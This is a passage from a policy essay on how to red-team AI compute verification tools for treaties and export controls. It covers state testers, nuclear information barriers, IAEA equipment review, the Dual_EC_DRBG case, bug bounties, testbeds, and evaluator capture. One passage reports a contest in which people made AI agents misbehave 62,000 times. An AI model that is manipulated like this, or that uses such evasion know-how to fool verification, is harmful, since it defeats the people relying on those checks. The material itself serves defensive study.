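Bringing them into scope would take a new protection profile, and the relying parties would have to lead the drafting. The profile would name the operator as the attacker, assume that attacker has unlimited access and many spare chips, and require the maker to claim that the tool's reports are true as well as that its keys are safe. It would also have to protect operators from a tool that leaks their model weights. The United States would need such a profile first in any case, because the American Common Criteria scheme accepts products only against profiles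 it has approved. The second version of the profile for dedicated security components came four years after the first, while the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department one year to impose its first mechanisms. In that year, Commerce could realistically require FIPS 140-3 validation of the part that holds the keys, but it would need another way to test everything else.

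## Testing by governments and treaty parties

A Common Criteria laboratory can pass a product at the highest level while knowing of an attack that a state could easily carry out. This is a serious gap for a tool meant to support a treaty, because the likely cheater is a state. One response is that only attackers who work for a state can test such a tool properly.

### The case for state teams

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect attempts to cheat on an AI agreement to come from well-resourced states, and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, raise the same doubt about confidential computing, which uses trusted execution environments to hide code and data from whoever runs the machine. They think a state with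 strong cyber skills might exploit flaws in it to steal the hidden data or falsify the results. They note that Nvidia did not intend the version in its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

Civilian testers get little practice against a government that is cheating on a treaty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts, and many of the security specialists from universities and industry said the treaty scenario differed from the ones they usually plan for. A tester can normally trust somebody, such as the chip's designer or the cloud company. Under a treaty, the designer, the factory, the cloud company and the user may all be cheating together on their government's orders.

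Intelligence agencies employ people who know how to work like that. These people may also know of unpublished attacks and of what the other side can do. Outsiders can't easily judge how much better they would be than a good civilian team, because they keep their methods secret. Such people are also scarce, and testing a location check aimed at resellers with a few hundred chips may not require them.

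### Two proposals

Baker and colleagues propose starting with development and pilot projects, followed by "world-class red teaming", then manufacture and adoption. This order is meant to make good use of organisations that have little time to spare. Testing before manufacture also matters because precise monitoring might require one sensor or network tap for every AI chip in a data centre. That would mean making and installing millions of them, so a fault found after production would be very expensive to fix.

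In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed that a planned AI Verification Consortium coordinate the building of a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify all the work. Tests of separate components don't necessarily show how they will behave together, so IFP wants "the Intelligence Community and other top-tier operators" to look for ways of evading the whole system. It also says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. With so few, the same people could easily end up both building the tools and attacking them.

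Both proposals are open to testing by groups other than states. IFP allows for other skilled teams, and Baker and colleagues suggest an international competition run by NIST as an alternative to the agencies.

### What the host fears and what the inspector fears

Attackers who work for a state can help its government find out whether a tool's reports will be accurate. They are much less useful for reassuring a foreign operator that the tool isn't being used to spy, especially if they normally spy on that operator's country.

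Nuclear arms control has the same difficulty. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a warhead, but the host can't let the inspector see the measurements, because they might reveal how the weapon works. The usual solution is an "information barrier", a system that compares the measurements with an agreed criterion and shows only a pass or a fail. The inspector then has to trust the system without seeing the measurements.

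Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, explains the terms that specialists use for the two sides of this problem:

- **Authentication** is for the inspector. It covers the procedures that verify that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it in a way that compromises its results.
- **Certification** is for the host. The owner of the items being measured verifies that the equipment does not reveal sensitive information.

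This meaning of certification is much narrower than the one in Common Criteria, and "host certification" is a clearer name for it. For an AI tool, the operator and its government are the host, and the relying party is the inspector.

In host certification, specialists check the equipment for stray radio signals, sounds and electrical signals on its cables. They also look for indirect leaks, such as Tolk's example of a radiation detector that finishes counting quickly, which suggests a strong source. In authentication, inspectors read the source code, X-ray the hardware and compare it with a trusted copy. Ordinary performance tests are not enough, because a device might contain a "hidden switch" that makes it work correctly during tests and give false results in use.

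If the host and the inspector design a device together and agree on every component and line of code, the host knows what the device could leak and the inspector knows what an untampered unit looks like. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties to an AI agreement use the same taps and sensors, with open-source designs that are as simple as possible.

Random selection makes it risky to tamper with individual units. Suppose the host supplies 20 units, and the inspector picks one at random for use and five others to take apart in a laboratory. If the host alters one unit, the inspector has a 5% chance of picking it for use. Altering more units raises that chance, but also makes it more likely that one of them ends up in the laboratory. Assuming the laboratory always recognises an altered unit, the host does best by altering three. It then has about an 8% chance of getting an altered unit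 into use undetected, while the laboratory has a 60% chance of finding one. The host can protect itself in the same way when the inspector supplies the equipment.

Inspecting a device after use is harder. Once it has measured something secret, its memory may contain the secret, so the host will not let the inspector take it away. Tolk says random selection has to stop at that point, and that such devices need the best available seals.

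Testing is much easier on a simple device than on a GPU. Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect an advanced chip fully without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. Taking apart a random sample still helps if a cheater would have to alter many chips. If an operator has altered 100 out of 10,000, taking 100 apart gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one, provided the laboratory can recognise the change. If altering one chip is enough to defeat the system and the operator alters only one, the chance falls to 1%. Engineers can reliably examine simpler chips made with older methods, which is a good reason to use such chips in taps and meters.

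### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began working together on an information barrier in 2007. The two countries' paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), calls the project the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to collaborate on this research. They agreed on a design, and each built a prototype that measured gamma radiation, showed a green or red light, and deleted the data.

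The device was modular, so the inspector could have the host swap any part before use and then check the part that was removed. Even after use, the inspector could examine every module except the one that processed the data. This is a good compromise, but one limitation is that the excluded module also decides the colour of the light.

The two countries tested the prototypes in Norway in June 2009, during a mock dismantlement of a nuclear bomb. Norway played the nuclear-weapon state, Britain played the inspector, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The device gave the right answer all four times. The inspectors reported a high degree of confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, even though authentication and host certification were only "played notionally" and nobody had authenticated the equipment that the host supplied. None of the measures could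 prove that the object was the declared weapon.

In December 2010, the UK and Norway held another exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Britain now played the nuclear-weapon state, put security first, and was less helpful than the previous host. The UK–Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) records that the host insisted on supplying and handling the seals, but let the inspectors choose them at random and check them once they were in place. Random selection "went some way to compensate" for the host's control of the equipment. But the host said little about how the container was built, so the inspectors could not judge how well the seals would work on it. They completed the visit with little confidence in the results.

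The inspectors' confidence seems to have depended more on how cooperative the host was than on whether the equipment was sound. A programme for AI verification tools should therefore rely on what testers tried and what happened, and give little weight to how confident they feel.

The team improved the device and, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), tested it on plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and against internationally recognised samples in 2014. They wrote the software in both a high-level and a low-level programming language to see which version would be easier to authenticate. In 2015 the device was still a research tool. The two governments described authenticating equipment and keeping track of it afterwards as "elaborate and time-consuming", but they believed joint design could help give both sides confidence.

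Two friendly governments spent eight years on a box with a red light and a green light, as a research project without urgency. An AI agreement between rivals would need more complicated devices, probably much sooner. There is some precedent for rivals working together. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on ways for the agency to check material from nuclear weapons without seeing classified details.

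### How the IAEA reviews its equipment

The IAEA already relies on cameras, seals and detectors in buildings run by the people it is checking, and inspectors may not visit this equipment for months. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* explains that data from unattended devices must be authentic, and that some readings must also stay hidden from the operator. An operator who knew the exact readings and the instrument's accuracy might be able to hide small diversions within the margin of error. Publishing everything about a verification tool could therefore make it weaker.

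Before the IAEA authorises a new device, an independent team looks for weaknesses in it. Member states run support programmes that develop equipment for the agency, and *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, explains that the review goes through a different state's programme from the one developing the device. An AI agreement could easily copy this rule, so that no country gives the final verdict on a tool it built.

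The system's weakness is that it is slow, and authorisation can take several years. Haddal and colleagues warn that any change made after the review could introduce new risks, and they recommend another review after every modification. AI tools that receive regular firmware updates would need a much faster process.

A device can also fail the review after years of development. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) describes an alternative that the General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested in 1998, in which reviewers join the designers at the earliest possible stage. Developers used this approach for the VOID-3, an adhesive seal for the IAEA. It costs more and takes longer, but it lowers the risk that the finished device is unusable. But reviewers who helped design a seal are no longer independent of it, so someone else should do the final review.

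In an article published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, critics complained that the IAEA has long adopted domestic equipment, usually American, with little or no change. Staff at US national laboratories replied that they had modified the seals first, but the critics examined them and found the changes very minor. Domestic seals are designed to catch intruders, not the site's owner, so review by a foreign team is valuable only if the team starts from the right attacker.

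### Dual_EC_DRBG

A state that finds a fault in a verification tool may prefer to keep it secret. Its spies could use the fault to steal model weights from other countries, or its own companies could use it to cheat. If the state reported nothing, no one else could tell whether it had found no faults or was hiding one.

The best-known warning comes from American cryptography. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods of generating the random numbers that secret keys depend on. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used constants from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the constants could have kept a matching secret that would let anyone who had it predict the generator's output. They did not accuse anyone of doing so.

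NIST left the generator in the standard, and companies kept selling validated products that contained it. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator, and in 2014 it dropped the generator from its recommendations. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA held the secret.

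The FIPS 140 laboratories had no reason to raise an alarm, because a generator with this kind of secret weakness still produces correct outputs and passes the algorithm tests. The people who raised the doubt in 2007 had no official role in validating the products, and nobody had to act on what they found.

NIST depended on the expertise of the NSA, which had conflicting aims, and a public warning had little effect until a leak six years later. An AI verification programme that relied on one intelligence agency would be in a similar position. The comparison with treaty testing is imperfect, because the NSA was advising on a standard and was not a red team concealing its results.

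Governments can also have good reasons to keep a weakness secret temporarily. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government before the public about the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. But while a weakness in a verification tool is kept secret, the other party to the agreement is still relying on the tool.

### Testing by rivals

The most promising safeguard is for rival states to test the same device separately. Tolk assumes that all parties to a nuclear agreement will do their own vulnerability assessments. If the United States and China both install the same network tap, a fault that lets American operators cheat will usually let Chinese operators cheat too. Suppose each country's team independently has a 60% chance of finding a particular fault. If the American team finds it, there is a 60% chance that the Chinese team has found it too. By keeping quiet, the Americans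 would accept the risk that China is already cheating undetected.

This incentive disappears when only one side can use the fault. The weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, for example, was useful only to someone with the matching secret. The solution is to settle constants and signing keys during joint design, so that no party supplies one alone. The incentive is also weak for export controls, where the United States would rely on location checks in other countries without accepting the same checks at home.

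Joint teams would make it harder to hide a discovery, since each side could watch the other work. But no intelligence agency will show a rival its best methods, so a joint team would probably be better at checking that devices match the agreed design than at finding out what a state could do to them. Norway and Britain noticed that hosts and inspectors became friendlier as their 2009 exercise went on. They thought this helped build trust, but that both sides needed to stay professionally detached.

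It would make sense for joint teams to check the design and for each state to attack the device privately as well. The parties would need a way to settle disputes, because a government that wanted to delay an agreement could claim to have found a fault too secret to describe. They could require that government to demonstrate the fault on a fresh unit, so the other side would see the device's false report without learning how the attackers produced it.

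A duty to report faults would also be useful, although it is hard to enforce because nobody can prove what an agency knows. Withholding a fault would then breach the agreement, which could have serious consequences if a leak later exposed it. Within one country, the duty could be firmer. For example, the US Commerce Department could refuse to count an agency's test unless a senior official confirmed in writing that the agency had reported every fault it found.

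A neutral third party could also do the testing. Baker and colleagues think operators may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal information or sabotage equipment. But third parties may take longer to set up, and they lack the intelligence capabilities of major states. They could check whether a tool leaks secrets while the rival states focus on whether it can be fooled.

### The talks between the United States and China

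The United States and China now have at least a diplomatic channel in which they could discuss this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

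Neither government appears to have announced any joint testing of verification tools. IFP had suggested that the dialogue start fairly modestly, with the two sides discussing which verification technologies they might use and in what situations, including whether they would audit each other directly or bring in a third party.

Governments could start testing before they agree on any limits to AI. Britain and Norway worked from an invented treaty between two invented countries, and used cobalt instead of nuclear weapons material so that no mistake could give away a weapons secret. American and Chinese teams could do something similar with a power meter or a simple network tap, on machines running an AI model that anyone can download.

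## Testing by open contests and independent testbeds

In open testing, organisers give many outsiders access to real hardware, reward those who break it, and publish what happened. Supporters expect this to uncover more faults than a closed evaluation, because a crowd will try things that a single team with one plan would not. The public record also lets a relying party see what the attackers tried, whereas an intelligence agency that attacks a verification tool will keep its methods secret and may keep its findings secret too.

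NIST argues that fixed tests of AI systems' security fall behind because real attackers keep adapting their techniques to the target. It says competitions in which people attack real models and defences give a better idea of how those defences will hold up. An essay in IFP's Launch Sequence series applies similar reasoning to verification hardware, and recommends designing it in the open so that independent researchers can check it for backdoors and come to trust it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, calls the principle "Security by Scrutiny" in its *Request for Proposal* (2026), which seeks a partner to run an open contest for AI agents.

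Nobody appears to have published results from an open contest on an AI verification tool, so the nearest evidence comes from other hardware.

### DARPA's bug bounty

In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran its first bug bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for the faults they find. The targets were experimental processors that research teams had designed to block seven common types of attack in which software exploits a hardware weakness. DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that between July and October, more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours attacking more than 980 processors and found 10 valid vulnerabilities, seven rated "critical" and three "high". That is about 22 hours per researcher and 1,300 hours per vulnerability.

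How the researchers found the faults supports the case for open contests. DARPA had supplied deliberately flawed programs for them to exploit, but most of the reports came from a looser challenge, in which researchers could write any flawed program they liked, as long as exploiting it contradicted the designers' security claims. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* explains that most of the critical faults arose where the hardware, its firmware and the operating system interacted. A laboratory that tests one component at a time from a fixed list could easily miss faults like these.

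The designers repaired some of the faults during the contest, and the researchers then checked the repairs. There were four of these repairs according to the press release and three according to DARPA's contest website.

DARPA did not report a laboratory evaluation of the same processors, so its contest doesn't show that a crowd finds more flaws than a closed evaluation. The contest also wasn't fully open, because DARPA drew the attackers from a community of researchers already vetted by Synack, a security company (DARPA, 2020).

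A bigger limitation for AI verification is that the researchers never touched the hardware. They remotely attacked processors that were emulated on programmable chips in Amazon's cloud, whereas an operator who owns the building can also tamper with the equipment directly. A bounty of this type would suit the software in a verification tool, such as the service that checks attestations, but it would provide no evidence about seals, sensors or keys that an attacker might extract by hand.

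### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing, a startup that develops location and power-monitoring tools, is setting up tests in which the attackers have physical access. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project inside an unnamed government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Lucid will fit verification equipment to two of the institute's servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, and test it while the servers do real work.

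The first round covers three claims that an operator might make:

- Where the computing happens. Security hardware gives each server an identity, and auditors check the server's physical location against it.
- How the operator uses the chips. The operator signs a list of its jobs, and the system compares the list with power and network readings.
- Which model the servers have loaded. Trusted execution environments in the processors and GPUs attest to the model and the software that runs it.

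An extra computer inside the cluster compares all these signals and issues a signed receipt. It does not keep a copy of the full traffic, which protects the institute's users. The design relies on several sources of evidence, so an operator who defeats one may still be detected through another.

Lucid builds and repairs the system. The institute has authority over the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review beforehand. The two agree on publication rules before testing starts, and Lucid promises that negative results will be published too. This arrangement is far more independent than anything Nvidia has described for Fleet Intelligence. It is also realistic, because the institute controls the machines and can let the red team work from the same position as a cheating operator.

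Lucid lists four targets for accepting the system. The system's estimates of computing work, based on power readings, must be within 10% of H100 benchmarks. It must detect network traffic above approved thresholds and unauthorised changes in the GPUs' location. Lucid must also repair every vulnerability rated "high" or "critical" that the red team finds during the test cycle.

Only the first target has a number. An error of 10% across 16 GPUs equals the work of fewer than two GPUs. Across 100,000 GPUs, it could equal the work of 10,000 if the errors all go in the same direction and an operator learns to exploit them. Lucid gives no required success rate or number of attempts for the two detection targets, so catching one move out of one would meet the location target as written, although catching 50 out of 50 would be much stronger evidence.

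A different problem with the repair target is that it's easiest to meet if the red team finds nothing. The target also depends on how severity is rated, which Lucid does not specify. DARPA used version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. On that scale, an attack that requires physical contact with the machine scores at most 6.8 out of 10 if the damage stays within the component attacked. That counts as "medium", even if the attacker gains complete control of the component. The scale makes sense for ordinary products, whose owners can lock attackers out. But an operator has physical access to a tool in its own building, so Lucid and the institute should agree on a scale that does not lower an attack's score for requiring that access.

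Lucid acknowledges other limits of the testbed, which it says "is not a treaty-grade verification stack". The testbed has 16 GPUs in two servers, far fewer than a frontier cluster, and nobody knows how to scale it to 100,000 chips. Lucid expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices required and making sure that each one is properly installed. The system can't detect chips the operator hasn't declared. It limits and measures accidental leaks of information but does not eliminate them.

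In a post written after 28 July 2026, Amodo described the testbed as already operating, but neither Lucid nor the institute appears to have published any results by early December. If the project's 18-month term began in summer 2026, it will end around the start of 2028. The first location rules under the Chip Security Act could be due in December 2027, so regulators would need interim results to use this work in time.

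### A contest between operators

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would build a pilot data centre and set up shared testbeds with hardware contributed by AI and cloud companies. Researchers from companies, governments and non-profits could use the testbeds to tamper with verification tools and break them.

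It would also offer small prizes for problems that are easy to specify. One of the two problems IFP suggests is working out what type of work a data centre is doing from its power use, temperature and similar readings. This is much easier when nobody is hiding anything, so IFP would reward only methods that resist tampering. The other is speeding up cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, which are currently too slow for large models. ZPrize, a series of industry-funded competitions, has already paid out over $4 million for faster proofs of this kind, with average gains between 2.3-fold and 11.3-fold. All the entries are open source.

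The more original proposal is an "adversarial grand challenge", in which AI companies, national AI institutes and other teams would submit designs for verification systems. Judges would review the designs on paper for weaknesses and choose the best. Each winning team would get a development budget and full access to its own small cluster, which would draw perhaps just under a megawatt and run real AI work.

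The teams would then make mock agreements. They might promise to run finished models without training new ones, or never to run a particular model. Each team could install its verification tools on its own cluster, and on another team's cluster if both agreed. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.

A Common Criteria laboratory estimates how difficult it is to attack a given product. IFP's contest would measure how often a motivated operator gets away with cheating when it can choose its own method and the other side has several sources of evidence. It would also test whether that evidence can convince a neutral judge, which matters under a treaty because the accused will deny cheating. Laboratories aren't set up to answer either question.

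Another advantage of offering prizes for undetected cheating is that successful cheaters, who normally keep quiet, have to come forward to collect the money.

IFP's outline includes no penalty for false accusations. The organisers would need one, because otherwise a team could accuse everyone and might sometimes be right. ARIA is planning a contest for AI agents and proposes to score each agent on both security and usefulness, because an agent that refuses to deal with anyone leaks nothing but is no use. Similarly, a verification tool that raises an alarm every day would catch every breach, so the organisers of a grand challenge should also count how often a tool flags an honest team. ARIA's contest is less relevant than its scoring method, since the contest will begin with purely digital tasks and may add physical verification technology later.

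Some kinds of cheating would not show up in either contest. IFP gives the examples of blackmailing an employee and planting a backdoor in the hardware, and expects experts to spot these more easily by examining the design on paper. Such reviews are cheap and don't have to wait for a consortium. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has already published a first, high-level design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and invited readers to attack it "on the drawing board" before laboratory testing.

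IFP also accepts that a mock contest will almost certainly not match what the best state attackers would do against a real agreement. It presents the contest as better than developing tools without any adversary, but still wants intelligence services to test the tools.

### One red team for several builders

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals issued in May, offers £20 million in funding, rather than prizes in an open contest, for security software whose main properties are backed by mathematical proofs that a computer can check. ARIA plans to fund three to six teams to build the software, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one central red team, with £2 million to £3 million. No organisation can serve as both a builder and the red team.

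The work runs in eight-week cycles. For the first six weeks, the builders develop a component and prove that it meets a stated specification. Meanwhile, the red team prepares its attacks, with full access to view the builders' work. It then spends a week trying to break every team's system. In the last week, the builders study the red team's reports and choose their next target.

Red-teaming is useful even for software that comes with a proof, because the proof covers only what the specification covers. ARIA wants the red team to look for incomplete specifications, attackers the builders did not consider, and assumptions that will not hold in real use. A Common Criteria security target can have the same weaknesses.

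An AI verification programme could copy several features of this arrangement. A single red team will see the same mistakes recur in different products, and ARIA expects it to report those patterns. The team can retest a repaired or extended system within two months. Its reports must describe failed attacks as well as successful ones, so readers can tell whether a system survived a serious attempt to break it or was only lightly tested.

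The schedule is tight, though. The red team has one week per cycle to attack all the systems, after preparing for them in parallel, whereas DARPA's researchers had about three months. If ARIA fits in seven full cycles by the end of November 2027, with three to five systems in each, the team's budget is roughly £60,000 to £140,000 per test. A single team also has its own habits and blind spots, which repeated testing won't fix. Adding a public bounty in the later cycles, when the systems are more stable, would make sense.

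ARIA's call covers software that an attacker can reach over a network or an internal connection, rather than AI verification hardware as such. Physical leaks and supply-chain attacks fall outside the type of threat it aims to eliminate. Possible targets include software that checks a machine's start-up and attestations, and software for running AI models securely. There is no record yet of how well the arrangement works. In November 2026, ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months".

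### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed prize does not prove that a tool is secure, though the company offering it will want to present it that way. Suppose a company offers $1 million to anyone who can make its location tool report a false position, and after a year nobody has claimed the money. The tool may be secure, but it may also be that the prize was too small, the rules were too restrictive, the hardware was too hard to get, or the people capable of it were busy with other work.

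An unclaimed prize is stronger evidence that a tool has no serious fault if the contest was likely to expose one. Say a regulator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the tool has a serious fault, and the prize goes unclaimed for a year. If the contest had an 80% chance of exposing such a fault, the regulator should lower that estimate to about 17%. If it had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall to about 44%.

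Organisers can't know this chance exactly, but they can learn something about it, most simply by recording how many people took part, how long they spent, what access they had and what they tried. DARPA's bounty would have provided some evidence of security even if nobody had found a fault, because skilled people spent 13,000 hours on it. A prize announced on a website, with no record of who tried for it, provides much weaker evidence.

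A better method is to plant faults. If the organisers hide ten in a test version of the tool and contestants find eight, the organisers have some reason to think the contest catches most faults of that kind. They would have to choose the faults carefully, because invented faults tend to be easier to find than real ones. The contestants shouldn't know how many there are.

IFP's grand challenge would produce better evidence than an ordinary bounty, because the organisers could count attempts. If teams secretly broke their agreements 30 times and the others caught them every time, the organisers could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such violations would go undetected. This assumes that the 30 attempts were independent, and it applies only to cheats about as capable as the contestants. It would therefore be reasonable to rely on such a result for export controls on small resellers, but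 much less so for a treaty with a major power.

### Contestants who hold back

People who find a serious fault may not report it, and instead save it for a later round with a bigger prize or sell it to somebody who wants to cheat. IFP puts the price of an advanced AI server in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000 for a server with eight GPUs, a shipment of 10,000 GPUs is worth $250 million, so a smuggling ring could pay far more than a $1 million prize for a reliable way to hide it.

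A prize may not have to match what the black market pays, because most security researchers would not sell to smugglers at any price. Competition also discourages contestants from keeping a fault secret, since someone else could find it and claim the reward, and this risk grows as more people take part. Competition works less well for faults that only one or two teams in the world could find, which are likely to be the most valuable.

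Organisers can also reduce the temptation to wait by paying more for early findings and requiring winners to explain their method fully before they receive any money. Without that explanation, a team in a grand challenge might cheat successfully, collect the prize and use the same trick in the next round, and nobody would learn how to prevent it. Screening contestants, as Synack did for DARPA, makes it riskier for them to sell findings to a smuggler, but it also reduces the number of people who can take part.

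ARIA will largely avoid this problem by paying its red team under a service contract that ties payments to each cycle's work, so the team has no reason to hold back a fault for a bigger reward. The contract can't stop a dishonest employee from selling a fault, but it makes clear who is responsible for reporting faults.

### Expensive hardware and scarce experts

Open contests work best when the target costs almost nothing to attack. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. They made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times, for $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success. A contest can't reach that scale if every contestant needs a GPU server to take apart.

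According to IFP, a system that fills a rack can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions. Physical testing also destroys equipment. A smuggler with 10,000 GPUs can spare 20 to learn how to defeat a tool, but Lucid's testbed has only 16, and the institute's users are running real work on them.

Testers can share some of the hardware. DARPA's contractor Galois built a platform that gave hundreds of researchers remote access to the experimental processors, and DARPA (2021) later released it as open source. A similar platform could let many people test most of a verification tool's software at moderate cost. For physical attacks, organisers could lend machines to a few selected teams, as IFP proposes for its grand challenge. They could also ask manufacturers for faulty or outdated units, since an attacker can practise opening an enclosure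 without a working GPU inside it. Another good reason to test network taps and meters first is that they cost much less to replace than GPUs.

The shortage of people may be harder to fix. IFP's estimate of barely 50 specialists worldwide is probably a little strict, as FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers came to a meeting on the subject in May. Many of them build tools or work on related problems. The agenda in FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) listed what red-teaming frameworks the field needs as an open question. The organisers offered small research grants with quick decisions and advertised a week-long hackathon in Cambridge. These should bring in more people, though not necessarily experienced attackers.

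A contest needs people who are good at breaking hardware and software, but only a few specialists in AI verification, who can explain what the tool is for and judge whether an attack matters. The researchers in DARPA's bounty had not designed the processors they attacked, yet as a group they found ten faults after spending an average of 22 hours each.

AI models can also do a growing share of the work. ARIA will not consider a red team that doesn't use them, and notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. The newer Claude Mythos Preview found one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. With models like these, searching a tool's firmware and attestation software takes much less effort. They help less with seals and enclosures, because somebody still has to open the case, so a programme with few human experts should assign those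 experts to the hardware first.

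## Who pays the testers and who chooses them

ARIA will pay its red team itself and won't let the team build any of the software it attacks. In commercial certification, the product's maker usually pays the testers. Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the maker also chooses the laboratory, and the people who will rely on the certificate have no part in the contract.

The danger is evaluator capture, in which a tester or certification body drifts towards the interests of those it tests or depends on. This can happen without bribery. Ross Anderson, a security engineering professor at Cambridge, argues in the "System Evaluation and Assurance" chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* that a crooked result can come from managers who each follow their own department's incentives, without anyone doing anything clearly criminal.

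### How a laboratory comes to depend on the maker

Between 1985 and 2000, the US government evaluated security products itself, at taxpayers' expense, under a standard known as the Orange Book. An evaluation could take two or three years, so evaluated products were usually a generation or two behind the market. European governments then set up a scheme in which makers paid commercial laboratories, hoping to save public money and encourage competition, and Common Criteria adopted that model. Anderson calls the change "a pernicious innovation". It has not reliably prevented delays either. The H100, for example, waited a long time for its FIPS 140 certificate.

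Repeat business is the simplest route to capture. A maker that releases a new version every year or two needs each one evaluated, and a laboratory that passes the first without trouble can expect to get the next. A dissatisfied maker can go to a laboratory that asks fewer questions, charges less or finishes sooner. Most makers who want a cheap, quick evaluation are not trying to hide anything, but pressure on price and time can still weaken the evaluation, because an open-ended search for weaknesses is easier to shorten than a fixed list of tests.

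A customer can also ask for a narrow piece of work. Anderson describes how the promoters of a health database in Iceland, facing criticism from doctors over privacy, hired a licensed British laboratory to write a protection profile. According to Anderson, the laboratory restated the promoters' claims in Common Criteria language and left out flaws that critics had already discussed on Icelandic television.

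Certification bodies are supposed to correct this, but makers can often choose the certification body too. Nvidia had a good reason to take DRIVE OS to the Dutch scheme, because the American one would not have accepted it without an approved profile. But a maker could also choose a scheme because its reviewers are more lenient, and a government may hesitate to be strict if that would send evaluation work to another country.

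A certification body also has its own reputation to protect. Anderson describes how French officials wrote a relaxed profile for electronic tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, and sent it to a British laboratory that knew nothing about smartcards. The laboratory approved it. The British government opposed the profile but let the approval stand because rejecting the profile would have damaged confidence in Common Criteria. Anderson admits that people call him in only when something has gone wrong, so his cases show how capture can happen but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

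### The payment terminals

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) reported on two of the most widely used card payment terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Visa had approved both. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating the tamper detection cost over $25,000 per terminal, or adding a device to steal PINs cost that much, took more than ten hours, or triggered detection. The Ingenico terminal had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation.

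The researchers bought their terminals online for less than $20 each and concluded that neither met any of Visa's conditions. An attacker with basic technical skills and cheap equipment could record a customer's card details and PIN during a payment. The team demonstrated this for the BBC on a working terminal in a London shop. Both terminals protected the banks' own keys fairly well but protected customers poorly. Customers had no say in which terminal a shop bought, and banks often blamed them when money went missing.

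The researchers sent their findings to five organisations in November 2007. Ingenico never answered their questions, and Verifone, which by then owned the Dione brand, referred them to the other organisations. Dunn (2008), Visa's senior vice president for fraud management, replied that Visa already knew everything the paper said about the terminals' security, and asked how much work the attacks took. The question was fair, but prior knowledge is a strange defence when Visa's approval of the terminals was still in force.

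APACS insisted that "the evaluation process did not fail", according to Electronic Payments International, a trade publication. It kept the Ingenico terminal on its approved list. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson explain in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, their summary for the public, that APACS had approved the terminal "on the basis of a secret report from an undisclosed laboratory". GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the national Common Criteria scheme, replied that the terminal was only "evaluated" and not "certified". No certification body had supervised the work, so GCHQ had no knowledge of the device. Nobody could discipline the laboratory, because APACS would not say which country had licensed it.

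Drimer and colleagues partly blame the fact that makers choose and pay their evaluators. Their study makes this plausible but can't prove it, since no outsider has seen the contract or the report. They also suggest that no cheap, compact terminal could have met the requirements, in which case the laboratory had an impossible task. Even then, somebody should have told the banks that their standard was unrealistic, and a laboratory that depends on makers' fees is in a poor position to do so. Makers had offered more than 200 types of terminal for sale in Europe, and this was the first open evaluation of any of them, so the study doesn't show how many others would have failed.

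### The schemes' defence

GCHQ accepted that competition between laboratories could lower standards if nobody supervised them, but replied that British laboratories were supervised. The national accreditation service audited them regularly, and the certification body took a direct part in each evaluation that led to a certificate. The terminal case supports this defence to some extent, because the step missing there was the one GCHQ relied on.

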